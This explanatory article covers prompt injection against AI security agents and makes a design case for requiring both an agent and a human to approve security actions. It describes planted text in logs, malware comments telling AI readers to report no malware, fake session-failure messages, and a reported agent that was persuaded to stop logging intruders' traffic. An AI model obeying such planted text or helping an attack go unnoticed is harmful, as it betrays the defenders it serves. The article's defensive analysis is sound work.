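# Requiring both an AI agent and a human to approve security actions: how far it resists manipulation

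## How do attackers manipulate an AI security agent?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and responds to them. It works mainly from logs, which are records of events on servers, firewalls and laptops, such as web requests and attempted logins. Detection software scans the logs and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. An analyst then triages the alert, which means deciding whether it reflects a real attack, how serious it is and what to do next. The work is repetitive, and organisations have begun to hand part of it to AI. The security company Mimecast found in 2026 that 55% of the organisations it surveyed use AI for threat detection and monitoring, up from 46% a year earlier, according to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*.

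An AI security agent uses a large language model (a model trained to read and produce text) to read security data and recommend or take defensive actions, such as blocking a network address or disabling an account. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes a common design in which software fetches a batch of logs or alerts and gives them to the model with a question. The model returns a label for each event, a summary of the incident or a recommended response. Other agents read incoming email or analyse suspected malware. *In the Wild* (Check Point Research, 2025) describes malware-analysis systems in which the model sometimes has authority to run commands on a computer.

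A wrong action can itself do damage, so an organisation may require both the agent and a human reviewer to approve consequential actions. The value of adding the human's approval depends partly on how easily an attacker can get the agent's approval.

### Why attackers can reach the agent

Attackers write much of what the agent reads. When a browser requests a web page, it sends the page's address and a short text identifying itself, and the server stores both. The sender can put anything in those fields. An attacker can also control the username in a failed login, the body of an email and the comments in a program file. Pandey and Bhujang point out that attackers need no extra effort to deliver this text, because the defender's systems log hostile traffic by design. A single request can probe a website for a weakness and carry a sentence addressed to the AI that will later read the log. The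 sender needs no password or existing access to the network.

Attackers can manipulate an AI security agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that it treats the text as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it examines as one run of text. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models don't separate instructions from data, so the centre warned that defenders may never fix prompt injection in the same way and can at best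 make it rarer or less damaging.

Hiding an instruction in material the agent reads also seems to work better than typing it to the model directly. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a competition in which people attacked many kinds of AI agents. Instructions hidden in websites, documents or emails succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. An agent whose job is to read logs and suspicious files will routinely encounter hidden instructions.

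### Three routes and two goals

An attacker can mislead the agent about one case, compromise the agent itself, or steal its credentials. The attacker gains much more from some of these than from others.

Misleading the agent affects a single judgement. The attacker plants text in a log entry that leads the agent to judge that entry harmless. The agent still judges other entries as before, so the attacker has to plant text again for the next one.

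A compromised agent is one whose outputs the attacker controls. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) documents an attack on AI agents that test other people's systems for weaknesses. When an agent connected to a malicious server, hidden instructions in the server's reply took control of the agent and let the attacker run commands on the tester's own machines. All 14 variants of the attack succeeded. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* describes a 2026 demonstration by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. Its researchers spread manipulative text through the documentation of an open-source software library, then asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to review the library's security. Both ran in a mode in which the agent approves its own commands. The agents could be led to run a malicious program without asking the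 user, and the same text worked unchanged on all four models the researchers tried. Both examples are researchers' demonstrations on agents that can run commands. An attacker could do much less with an agent that only labels log entries.

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials, the passwords and keys it uses to log in to other systems, can act in the agent's name without having to manipulate any model. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a French report from a 2026 security conference, Anthony Hervé of the security company Illumio observes that organisations often give an agent access to many servers at once. An intruder who gains that access doesn't have to spend time breaking into machines one by one. Hervé was describing a risk rather than an actual incident, and he added that not everyone could carry out such an attack.

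Whatever route they use, attackers want the agent either to do harm or to overlook an attack. The harm could be sending confidential data to an outsider or disabling the accounts of the staff who would respond to an intrusion. An agent made to overlook an attack might label it benign, leave it out of a summary or recommend that nobody respond. *Prompt injection*, by the email protection vendor Sublime Security, draws the same distinction between hijacking a mailbox agent and reversing a verdict on a malicious message.

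Manipulation that makes an agent overlook an attack is harder to notice than manipulation that makes it take a harmful action. Forwarding a customer database is outside the agent's job, whereas calling a phishing email harmless is a mistake it sometimes makes without being manipulated. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott make this point about the email attacks they see. Overlooking an attack also produces no request for action, so a reviewer whose task is to approve actions may never learn of it.

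### How often it works in tests

Pandey and Bhujang, whose paper appeared in May 2026, measured how often planted text causes a log-reading agent to overlook an attack. They generated logs modelled on two public research datasets, covering attacks such as path traversal (asking a web server for files outside the folder it should serve) and credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords in bulk). The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. To every malicious log they added one piece of manipulative text, in a randomly chosen field that a real attacker could have written. The text was of four kinds:

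- a plain command to disregard earlier instructions;
- a false claim of authority, in which a note posing as the work of SOC staff vouches for the event;
- forged structure, which imitates the markers at the end of a log and adds a finished verdict;
- a command made to look like encoded data.

They tested each kind of attack against four levels of defence. The lowest level gave the model the log fields with no protection. Structured prompting labelled each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. Sanitising added a filter that removed suspicious phrases before the model saw them. Constrained output kept the structured prompt but not the filter, and forced the answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten sentences.

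The model had three tasks: classifying each event, summarising it and recommending a response. Combining four kinds of text, four defences and three tasks gave 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious logs and 80 benign ones. An attack counted as a success if the model labelled a malicious event benign, wrote a summary that omitted the attack or presented the planted verdict as correct, or recommended doing nothing.

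The plain command, the best-known form of prompt injection, never changed a classification. It misled at most 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Commands posing as encoded data failed in every condition. Nearly all the successes came from false authority and forged structure:

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
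| Classification | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

When the planted text was a plain command or fake encoded data, the model still called none of the malicious logs benign, so it could recognise these attacks. The 68% in the top row is therefore due to the false claim rather than to the attacks being hard to spot.

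Summaries were the worst affected. Without defences, forged structure spoiled 96% of them, but none of those summaries explicitly described the event as benign. Instead, the agent left out the attack, played it down or wrote that nobody needed to act. A monitoring program that searched the agent's output for the word "benign" would have missed almost all of these summaries. A person who read the summary instead of the log would also have had little evidence that anything was wrong.

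The defences helped, though less than their average suggests. Across all tasks and kinds of text, the attacks' success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with structured prompts, 13.2% with sanitising and 11.8% with constrained output. But half the conditions in that average used two kinds of text that hardly work, which an attacker has no reason to choose. For the other two kinds, false authority and forged structure, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%. An attacker who knew the best text for each task would still succeed against the agent with constrained output in 33% of classifications, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

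Oddly, false authority worked on 15% of classifications under structured prompting but on 33% once the fixed output form was added. Sampling error for these rates is roughly ±7 to 9 percentage points, which could explain the difference between 15% and 22% but is unlikely to explain the rise to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that constraining the output comes too late, after the model has already taken in the false claim, and that a narrow choice of answers then tips more decisions towards benign. They did not test this explanation. The result does show that combining defences that each sound sensible does not necessarily improve protection.

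The study has several limits, which its authors acknowledge. It tested one model at one point in time, and that model is small and old by the standards of late 2026. The logs were synthetic. The attacker could not watch the agent's responses and adjust, which would probably have raised the success rates. The agent had no tools, so the study measured only whether it overlooked malicious logs, not whether it could be manipulated into harmful actions. Figures of this kind also age quickly. A simple simulator that the authors built from earlier published results predicted that plain commands would suppress 92% of malicious logs, but with the real model they suppressed 0%. A newer model might well resist false authority too, but it might equally fall for something that nobody has tried yet.

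Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) helps with two of those gaps because it tested seven models, including flagship ones, on real code. Cloudflare runs small programs for its customers on its network and uses AI to check them for abuse. In March 2026, its threat team found programs padded with thousands of lines of comments, written in several languages to assure any AI reader that the code was safe. The team then scattered varying amounts of similar comments through 100 programs it had confirmed as malicious or abusive, and asked the models to judge them, making 18,400 calls in total.

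On average, the models flagged 67.3% of the programs when no comments had been added and 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file. When comments made up more than a quarter of the file, the models flagged 99%, because they treated so much reassurance as a sign of fraud. Susceptibility varied a lot between models. One of the cheaper models dropped from 90% to 67% with as few as 20 comments, while one flagship model's rate barely changed when only a few were added.

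File size may explain some of the 14-point average drop. Files in which comments make up under 1% are likely to be large, and the models did badly on large files whatever the comments, flagging only 12 to 18% of those above 3 megabytes. Hiding a few malicious lines in a lot of ordinary library code worked better than every attempt to persuade the models.

### Attempts in the wild

Attackers have been trying this on real targets since at least 2025, and the public record of whether it works is thin.

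The malware sample that Check Point Research examined appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, in early June 2025. It contained text telling any AI that read it to ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tried the text on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and it failed on both. The malware was half finished, and the researchers took it for an experiment or a component of something else.

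Later examples are more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (June 2026) describes a program that steals data from Apple computers. SentinelLABS, a research group, attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, exhausted memory and failed operations, which imitate the format an analysis tool uses to pass data to its model. They are apparently meant to convince the agent that its session has broken down, so that it stops, cuts its report short or refuses to continue. Nobody has shown that this works. SentinelLABS studied the file without running it and reports no test of the messages on an AI agent. The ordinary scanners on VirusTotal did not flag the file at the time, but they do not read the messages as instructions, so this is not evidence that the messages work.

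ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a related trick from a Russia-aligned group attacking a target in Ukraine. The group put a request for dangerous weapons information in a comment at the start of a script, hoping that a model scanning the script would refuse to help and so never reach the malicious code below. ESET does not report that the attempt succeeded.

In email, the most common method is to hide harmless text in an ordinary phishing message. In the messages that Bertiger and Wescott analysed for Sublime Security in May 2026, attackers hid long stretches of this text from human readers with tiny or background-coloured type. One attacker copied a sportswear newsletter and another a passage from a romance novel. The hidden text gives an AI scanner a lot of innocent material to weigh against a few suspicious signs, but contains no instructions. Bertiger and Wescott report that overt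 commands account for less than 1% of the prompt injection they see. A month later, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described a password-stealing campaign that came closer to using overt commands. Its hidden text posed as browser data and was written in the voice of an AI assistant describing its own policy.

Sublime Security says its product caught all of these examples. Speaking to IT Brew about the hidden-text messages, Wescott said, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine circumstances in which it would. This is a vendor's account of its own product. The company can write only about the messages it noticed, so any it missed would probably not be in the article.

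*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a broader count from Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, traces such text through 84 malware samples in four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs. Attackers also copy one another. A two-line comment from the earliest family turned up word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four separate actors, over the following 15 months. Adding such a comment takes seconds, so even a modest success rate would justify it. However, the model has to be able to read the text, so a defender can search for it.

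One person has publicly claimed that a real attack on a log-reading agent succeeded. Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security company Check Point, told Clubic about a firm that used AI agents to look for attacks in its logs. He said intruders put an instruction in a free-text part of their web requests, telling the agent to stop recording traffic from a certain address for a few minutes. The agent complied, the attack went unrecorded, and a final hidden message told the agent to resume. The story is consistent with the experiments but goes further, because this agent could change what the firm recorded. Merveille did not name the firm and nobody has confirmed his account, so it is weak evidence.

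### Prompt injection as social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective prompt injections are now a form of social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person or an agent into acting against the interest they serve. Early injections were bare commands. As models learned to ignore these, attackers turned to plausible context, such as an email that refers to last week's meeting, lists some routine tasks and mentions in passing that the assistant has full authorisation to carry them out. OpenAI cites a similar 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time in testing.

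A filter can catch an injection that uses recognisable wording, but when the injection is a believable lie, the filter has to detect the lie, often without the background knowledge needed to expose it. OpenAI reports that filters placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch fully developed attacks. It compares the agent to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes fool the employee, so a sensible company has a separate system cap the refunds. OpenAI argues that designers should likewise assume that someone will eventually fool the agent, and should limit the damage a fooled agent can do.

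The log experiments support the first half of the argument. Bare commands failed on the classification task, while a false claim of authority succeeded 68% of the time, roughly what a fraud investigator would expect with human victims. The experiments support the case against filtering less fully. Fetterman argues for building tools that treat text inside a sample only as evidence, never as instruction. Structured prompting, a simple version of this, cut the 68% to 15%. However, it did nothing against forged structure in the same task, and the agent was still misled in three quarters of the summaries. Keeping instructions and evidence apart is worth doing, but an organisation could not rely on it alone.

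OpenAI's remedy also works much better against an attacker who wants the agent to take a harmful action than against one who wants it to overlook an intrusion. A cap on refunds works because it applies when the deceived employee tries to pay out. An agent deceived into sending data abroad or shutting down a server can likewise be stopped when it tries to act. ChatGPT has a safeguard of this type. When the safeguard detects that the assistant is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation. But an agent deceived into calling an intrusion harmless takes no action that such a safeguard could block or ask someone to confirm.

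## What does it mean to require both approvals?

Under the two-approval rule, a given outcome may happen only if the AI security agent and a human reviewer both approve it. Each can answer yes or no, which gives four possible cases:

| Agent approves? | Reviewer approves? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Happens |
| Yes | No | Does not happen |
| No | Yes | Does not happen |
| No | No | Does not happen |

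An attacker who wants an action to go ahead has to obtain both approvals, but one refusal is enough to block it. For example, if the action is disabling an account that an intruder is using, the intruder can block it by misleading only the agent. The rule therefore reduces false approvals (approving something that the organisation should have refused) and increases false refusals (refusing something legitimate).

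In the third row, the agent can veto a human, so the reviewer cannot go ahead alone even if the agent is wrong. An organisation could let the reviewer override the agent, but then one approval would be enough whenever the reviewer did so, and an attacker able to deceive the reviewer would try to trigger an override. Letting a second person approve in the agent's place avoids this, because the action still needs two approvals.

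A request that nobody answers should count as refused. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends refusing access unless something expressly permits it. A fault in such a system tends to block legitimate users, so people discover it quickly, whereas a fault in a system that allows everything except what it forbids tends to let too much through and may go unnoticed.

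### One request, from proposal to record

Suppose detection software raises an alert. A finance employee's account has logged in at 3 a.m. from a country where the company has no staff, and has started downloading payroll files. The organisation requires both approvals to disable an account. A request could then go through five steps:

1. The agent reads the alert and proposes disabling the account. Its proposal names the action, the account and the reason, and counts as the agent's approval.
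2. A separate program, the gate, receives the proposal and gives it a number. The gate fetches the evidence, here the login and download records, directly from the log store and shows it to the reviewer with the agent's reason.
3. The reviewer logs in with their own credentials and makes a decision on that numbered request.
4. The gate checks that both approvals refer to the same action on the same account and that neither has expired. It then disables the account, using credentials that the agent does not have.
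5. The gate records the request, the evidence, both answers and the result in a log that the agent cannot alter.

If the agent changes the account name after the reviewer has approved, the gate should treat the change as a new request, because the approval covered only the original account. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to be sceptical of any system that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check.

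Audit records also need protection, because an attacker can erase the traces of a break-in. The US standards agency NIST includes a control for this in its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. An older version of the control's text, in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve moving or deleting the audit records an organisation chooses to protect.

### Why the gate must sit outside the agent

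The gate is a deterministic policy check, fixed code outside the model that allows or blocks an action by written rules. It checks whether the reviewer's approval exists and ignores any note claiming that it does. Writing the rule into the agent's instructions instead, by telling it to ask a human before disabling any account, would save effort, but the rule would then be only as reliable as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. An attacker could plant a note claiming that the reviewer had already agreed, and a compromised agent could fail to ask.

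The agent must also have no other way to carry out the action. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object and to have a foolproof way of identifying who is asking. They describe one way to achieve it, a protected subsystem, which is a set of programs that alone can access certain data. One of their examples is a subsystem that allows a file to be changed only if two users agree.

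If the agent's own credentials can disable accounts directly, anyone who steals them can skip both approvals. If the credentials can only submit proposals, the thief can supply the agent's approval but still needs the reviewer's.

### Origins in banking, weapons and law

The rule is much older than computers. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from the US laboratory Sandia, describes an example from 1855. A British railway carrying gold towards Paris used safes with two locks and kept the keys apart so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves took the gold anyway. An insider gave them a wax impression of one key, and they made an impression of the other, which a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

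Two locks provide little protection if one person can get both keys. In 1904, a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained about attendants at safe-deposit companies "handling both keys, the boxholder at times not even within sight". Similarly, an agent that can operate the reviewer's computer while the reviewer is logged in can give both approvals.

The best-known version protects nuclear weapons. Pedersen cites a 1962 White House memorandum on weapon locks, whose aims included preventing a launch by a single disturbed individual and unauthorised use by American or allied forces. Later US Air Force rules forbid anyone to be alone in certain areas around a weapon and require each person working there to be able to quickly detect an incorrect or unlawful act. A second person who watches without understanding the work does not meet this requirement.

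Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computer security and called it separation of privilege. They credited the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that it was relevant to computer systems. If a mechanism needs two keys, its owner can give them to different people, organisations or programs. After that, Saltzer and Schroeder write, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the protected information.

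In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued that companies care mainly about keeping their data correct, whereas military computer standards had concentrated on secrecy. Their security policy, drawn from commercial practice, relies on separation of duty, which means dividing a critical task among different people. For example, one employee orders goods and another confirms that they have arrived, so a fake order comes to light when nothing is delivered. The two-approval rule differs slightly because both parties approve the same outcome, but the purchasing example shows why the second person needs information that did not come from the first.

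NIST calls the practice dual authorization. Its general control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised individuals to approve whichever commands or actions the organisation selects. The control is meant to reduce the risk from insiders, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely. The contents list of NIST's catalogue also includes dual authorization for destroying backups and wiping storage media.

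The European Union's AI Act contains a stricter rule for a narrower purpose, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This requirement, in paragraph 5, does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for this class of system apply from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the date from 2 August 2026.

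### When one of the two is a machine

Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for a program to hold one of the keys, but they were writing about programs that followed fixed rules, whereas an AI security agent can be persuaded to act wrongly. Most of the other texts assume two people. NIST refers to two individuals, so an agent and one reviewer probably would not meet its standard for dual authorization. The AI Act explicitly requires two people in addition to the machine. Paragraph 5 does not apply to sorting security alerts, but it shows that European legislators did not count the machine as one of the two checks.

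When both approvers are people, the rule works partly because recruiting an accomplice is risky. A dishonest employee has to reveal the plan to a colleague, who may report it, and both may be punished if it fails. An AI agent has no job to lose and cannot be held responsible. An attacker can also approach it by sending a web request, without meeting anyone at the company.

On the other hand, an agent cannot be bribed or frightened. Pedersen describes the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow Airport, in which robbers poured a flammable liquid over the two guards who had the keys and combinations to a vault. An insider had told the robbers which guards to threaten, and the same threat worked on both. An attacker facing an agent and a human reviewer may have to prepare planted text for the agent and a threat or deception for the reviewer, unless a single false story convinces both.

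Rotation also works differently when one approver is an AI agent. Pedersen cites advice from the International Atomic Energy Agency that partners should swap roles to avoid becoming complacent. An organisation can rotate its human reviewers and sometimes have the reviewer judge a case before the agent does. Replacing the agent with another copy of the same model would achieve little, because text that misled the first would probably mislead the second. A different model might help, given how widely the seven models in Cloudflare's tests varied.

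### The omission that nobody reviews

Now suppose that the intruder in the finance account has planted text that leads the agent to mistake the login for a scheduled test. The agent proposes no action, so the gate has no request to hold, the reviewer gets no alert, and the account stays active. The attacker had to mislead only the agent, even though every part of the system worked as designed.

The main weakness of reviewing only the actions an agent proposes is that the reviewer sees nothing when the agent proposes no action. Better training or a second reviewer would not help, because there would still be nothing to review. When planted text led Pandey and Bhujang's agent to recommend doing nothing, a reviewer who saw only proposed actions would have missed every such case. The AI Act's two-person check has a similar gap. It applies when someone acts on a match, so if the system fails to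 recognise a person, paragraph 5 does not require anyone to look again.

The solution is to require both approvals for the dangerous outcome, even if that outcome looks like inaction. For an alert about a real intrusion, the dangerous outcome is that somebody closes it and nobody responds. Requiring both approvals to close the alert is the same as letting either party keep it open by refusing.

In the finance example, an agent that believes the scheduled-test story can now only propose closing the alert. The reviewer can refuse the proposal, so the attacker has to mislead both the agent and the reviewer to get the alert closed.

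This works only if something other than the agent opens the alert. In the example, detection software did so before the agent read anything. If the agent reads raw logs and decides which events deserve an alert, an event it overlooks produces no alert for a human to review. The same problem arises if the agent can change what the organisation records. In Adrien Merveille's unconfirmed story, intruders persuaded a log-reading agent to stop recording their traffic. A rule about closing alerts would not have helped that firm, which would have needed a separate rule requiring both approvals to change the logging settings.

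Keeping an alert open does not stop an intruder either, because the intruder can carry on if nobody reads it. An organisation therefore needs a time limit after which an unanswered alert goes to someone else, and the alert must never close automatically when that limit passes.

### Four cases

The right place for the rule depends on which outcome would do the most harm and what happens while everyone waits.

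Releasing a quarantined email is the simplest case. The mail system has already held the message, so the dangerous action is releasing it, and the agent and the human should both have to approve that. If the agent is misled into refusing, or nobody answers, the message stays in quarantine, which may delay a customer's invoice. However, the rule protects only against messages that the system has quarantined. The phishing emails that Bertiger and Wescott described carried hidden text meant to get them past an AI scanner at the earlier scanning stage, and a message that gets through is delivered without needing either approval.

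Requiring both approvals to disable an account makes it harder for an attacker to lock out the staff who would respond to an intrusion. But it also lets either party keep a hijacked account active by withholding approval. The organisation can reduce this risk by keeping the alert about the account open until the account is disabled or both parties agree that the activity was legitimate. A misled agent could then delay the response but not end the investigation. Meanwhile, the organisation could let either party end the account's current sessions and require a new login, which would delay a genuine user by only a few minutes.

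Speed matters most when isolating a server (cutting it off from the rest of the network), because malicious software may spread while the reviewer is reading the request. NIST used to tell organisations not to require dual authorization where public or environmental safety depended on an immediate response, as the older wording in Tenable's *AC 3(2)* shows. NIST now asks them to consider the risk of requiring it.

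An organisation might let either the agent or the human isolate an ordinary server immediately, but require both to approve reconnecting it, to guard against putting an infected machine back on the network. An attacker could exploit this by misleading the agent into isolating healthy servers. Requiring both approvals for isolation makes more sense where an outage would be worse than a delay in isolating the server, as with a hospital's patient records.

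Both the agent and a human should have to approve closing a serious alert, for the reasons given above. An organisation may forget to require this because closing an alert can look like paperwork. If the agent decides how serious an alert is, an attacker can try to get it labelled minor, after which the agent can close it alone. Detection software or fixed rules should therefore set the initial level, and lowering it should need both approvals. Merging the alert into another one or creating a rule that suppresses similar alerts should also need both, since either can make the alert disappear. Reviewers will have to read every serious alert that the agent wants to close, which could take up much of their time in a busy SOC.

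### A second judgement or a confirmation

A reviewer can approve a request after judging the evidence independently or after merely confirming the agent's verdict. In the finance example, suppose the agent proposes closing the alert because the login "matches approved travel". A reviewer who approves because this explanation seems reasonable has checked only that the agent's conclusion follows from its account of events. A reviewer who checks whether that account is true, by looking in the company's travel records or phoning the employee on the number in the staff directory, has made an independent judgement.

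Confirmation can still catch a wrong account name, a contradictory explanation or an action plainly outside the agent's job. It is much less useful when the agent has accepted a lie and repeats it in a plausible summary.

The established versions of the rule require more than a signature. The Air Force requires the second person to be able to detect errors. NIST's control for system changes, in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, requires both people to have the expertise to tell whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. The AI Act requires each person to verify a biometric match separately. It also requires providers of high-risk systems to help the systems' human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

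Even careful judgements may not be fully independent. Two checks are independent if knowing that one was fooled does not change the chance that the other was. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary depends on the agent's reading of the case. A reviewer who reads the original logs depends on it less, but may still read the same planted text. The travel records and the phone call are better evidence because they did not come from the intruder, although an intruder who had broken into the travel system could have altered its records.

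## How much does the second approval raise the cost of an attack?

Let *a* be the chance that an attacker fools the agent on one try, and *h* the chance that the attacker then fools the reviewer. If the two checks are independent, the attacker has an *a* × *h* chance of getting both approvals on a single try. With *a* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.1, the attacker gets past the agent 30 times in 100 and past both 3 times in 100.

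The 0.3 is close to the success rates of Pandey and Bhujang's best planted text against a small, older model with constrained output. The 0.1 is an assumption, and real reviewers may do much better or worse. Independence is also an assumption. If every lie that fools the reviewer also fools the agent, the attacker's chance is 10% rather than 3%.

Newer agents are harder to fool. In July 2026, Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Opus 5 in a system card, the report a developer issues alongside a model. On a benchmark of hidden instructions, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark did not test agents that read security logs, so these rates may not apply to such agents. If *a* were 0.002, a reviewer with *h* = 0.1 would reduce the attacker's chance to 1 in 5,000 per try.

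The same system card gives an example of two layered checks, both automated. Professional testers made ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios, and 31.5% of the attempts succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with extended thinking. Anthropic then added a detector that examines incoming content and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The success rate fell to 0.08%, or one in 1,290 attempts. Anthropic says the two layers fail independently, but it doesn't report the attack success rate for each layer alone in this test, so readers can't check whether the combined rate equals the product of the separate rates.

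### Adding costs in an attack tree

The product rule gives the attacker's chance of success but not the cost. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced a simple way to work out costs. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of achieving it underneath, then breaks each into smaller steps. Steps meet at an OR node if any one of them is enough, and at an AND node if the attacker needs all of them. In one of Schneier's examples, learning a safe's combination by eavesdropping is an AND node because the attacker must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

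An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, because a sensible attacker would choose that one. An AND node costs the sum of its branches. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) formalized the method and showed that working upwards with these two rules gives the same answer for any diagrams that describe the same set of attacks.

The two-approval rule creates an AND node. The intruder who has hijacked a finance employee's account and wants the alert about it closed must manipulate both the agent and the reviewer. Suppose planting text for the agent takes 10 units of money or effort, and deceiving the reviewer, perhaps by phone, takes 100. If both steps always worked, closing the alert would take 110 units instead of 10.

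But the AND node is only one branch of the full tree. The intruder might instead steal an administrator's password and close the alert directly. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into a safe is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person more raises the price of the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of getting into the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the person for that amount instead. Similarly, a second approval can raise the cost of an attack only up to the cost of the cheapest way around the gate.

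### Paying for failed tries

The sum of 110 assumes that both steps succeed. In practice, failed attempts also add to the attacker's cost, as *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) assumes in its version of the method. The order of the steps also matters, because the reviewer sees a request only after the agent has approved it. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) has a separate type of AND node for steps that must succeed in a fixed order.

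Let *cA* be the cost of trying to fool the agent and *cH* the cost of trying to fool the reviewer. The expected cost of one success follows in three steps, provided the attacker can repeat failed tries:

1. Every try costs *cA*. The attacker spends *cH* only if the agent approves, which happens with chance *a*. The average cost of a try is therefore *cA* + *a*·*cH*.
2. Each try succeeds with chance *a*·*h*, so the attacker needs 1/(*a*·*h*) tries on average.
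3. Multiplying the two gives an expected cost per success of (*cA* + *a*·*cH*)/(*a*·*h*).

In the example, adding the reviewer makes a successful attack about 40 times as expensive. Against the agent alone, the attack costs an average of 10/0.3, or about 33. With the reviewer, each try costs an average of 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40, and the attacker needs about 33 tries, for a total of about 1,333.

The reviewer refuses nine requests out of ten, which raises the cost of an attack by a factor of ten. The remaining factor of four comes from the cost of trying to deceive the reviewer, which the attacker nearly always pays without success. The table shows how the result changes when one number changes and the others stay at *a* = 0.3, *h* = 0.1, *cA* = 10 and *cH* = 100.

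| Situation | Chance per try | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30% | 33 |
| Agent and reviewer | 3% | 1,333 |
| Agent half as easy to fool (*a* = 0.15) | 1.5% | 1,667 |
| Reviewer half as easy to fool (*h* = 0.05) | 1.5% | 2,667 |
| Reviewer who approves half the bad requests (*h* = 0.5) | 15% | 267 |
| Reviewer who costs nothing to deceive (*cH* = 0) | 3% | 333 |

Halving either the agent's or the reviewer's error rate halves the attacker's chance of success per try, but improving the reviewer raises the cost of an attack more. A better reviewer stops more tries after the attacker has already worked on getting past both checks, whereas a better agent stops more of them before the attacker has done any work on the reviewer.

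The attacker also saves money by waiting to see whether the agent approves before working on the reviewer. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, notes that attackers do better on average when they can act in order and respond to earlier successes and failures. If the attacker had to prepare both deceptions before every try, each try would cost 110, and the expected cost per success would rise from 1,333 to 3,667. An organisation should therefore avoid revealing the agent's decision to outsiders, for example through an automatic reply.

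A refusal by the reviewer should also cancel the agent's approval. Otherwise, the attacker could fool the agent once and then try the reviewer repeatedly, at an expected cost of 10/0.3 + 100/0.1, or about 1,033. The attacker's saving is modest here because the reviewer accounts for most of the cost. If approaching the reviewer cost only 1, keeping the agent's approval valid would cut the attacker's expected cost from 343 to 43.

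Expected cost is a better measure for some attackers than for others. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) recommends it for an attacker who wants to carry out many attacks on the same or similar systems cheaply. A criminal group sending the same planted text to thousands of companies fits that description. A spy who has spent months getting into one company may get only one try, and would care more about the 3% chance that it works than about expected cost.

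### When the attacker controls the agent

If the attacker has compromised the agent or stolen its credentials, then *a* = 1 and only the reviewer's check remains. The attacker's chance of success per try rises from 3% to 10%.

The expected cost appears to fall less, from 1,333 to 1,000 plus the cost of taking over the agent. But that calculation still assumes that each attempt to deceive the reviewer costs 100. A compromised agent can write its own requests and choose a plausible reason for each, so another attempt may cost almost nothing. If each request cost 1, the attacker would spend about 10 per success. The reviewer would then protect the organisation mainly by noticing the run of bad requests and raising the alarm.

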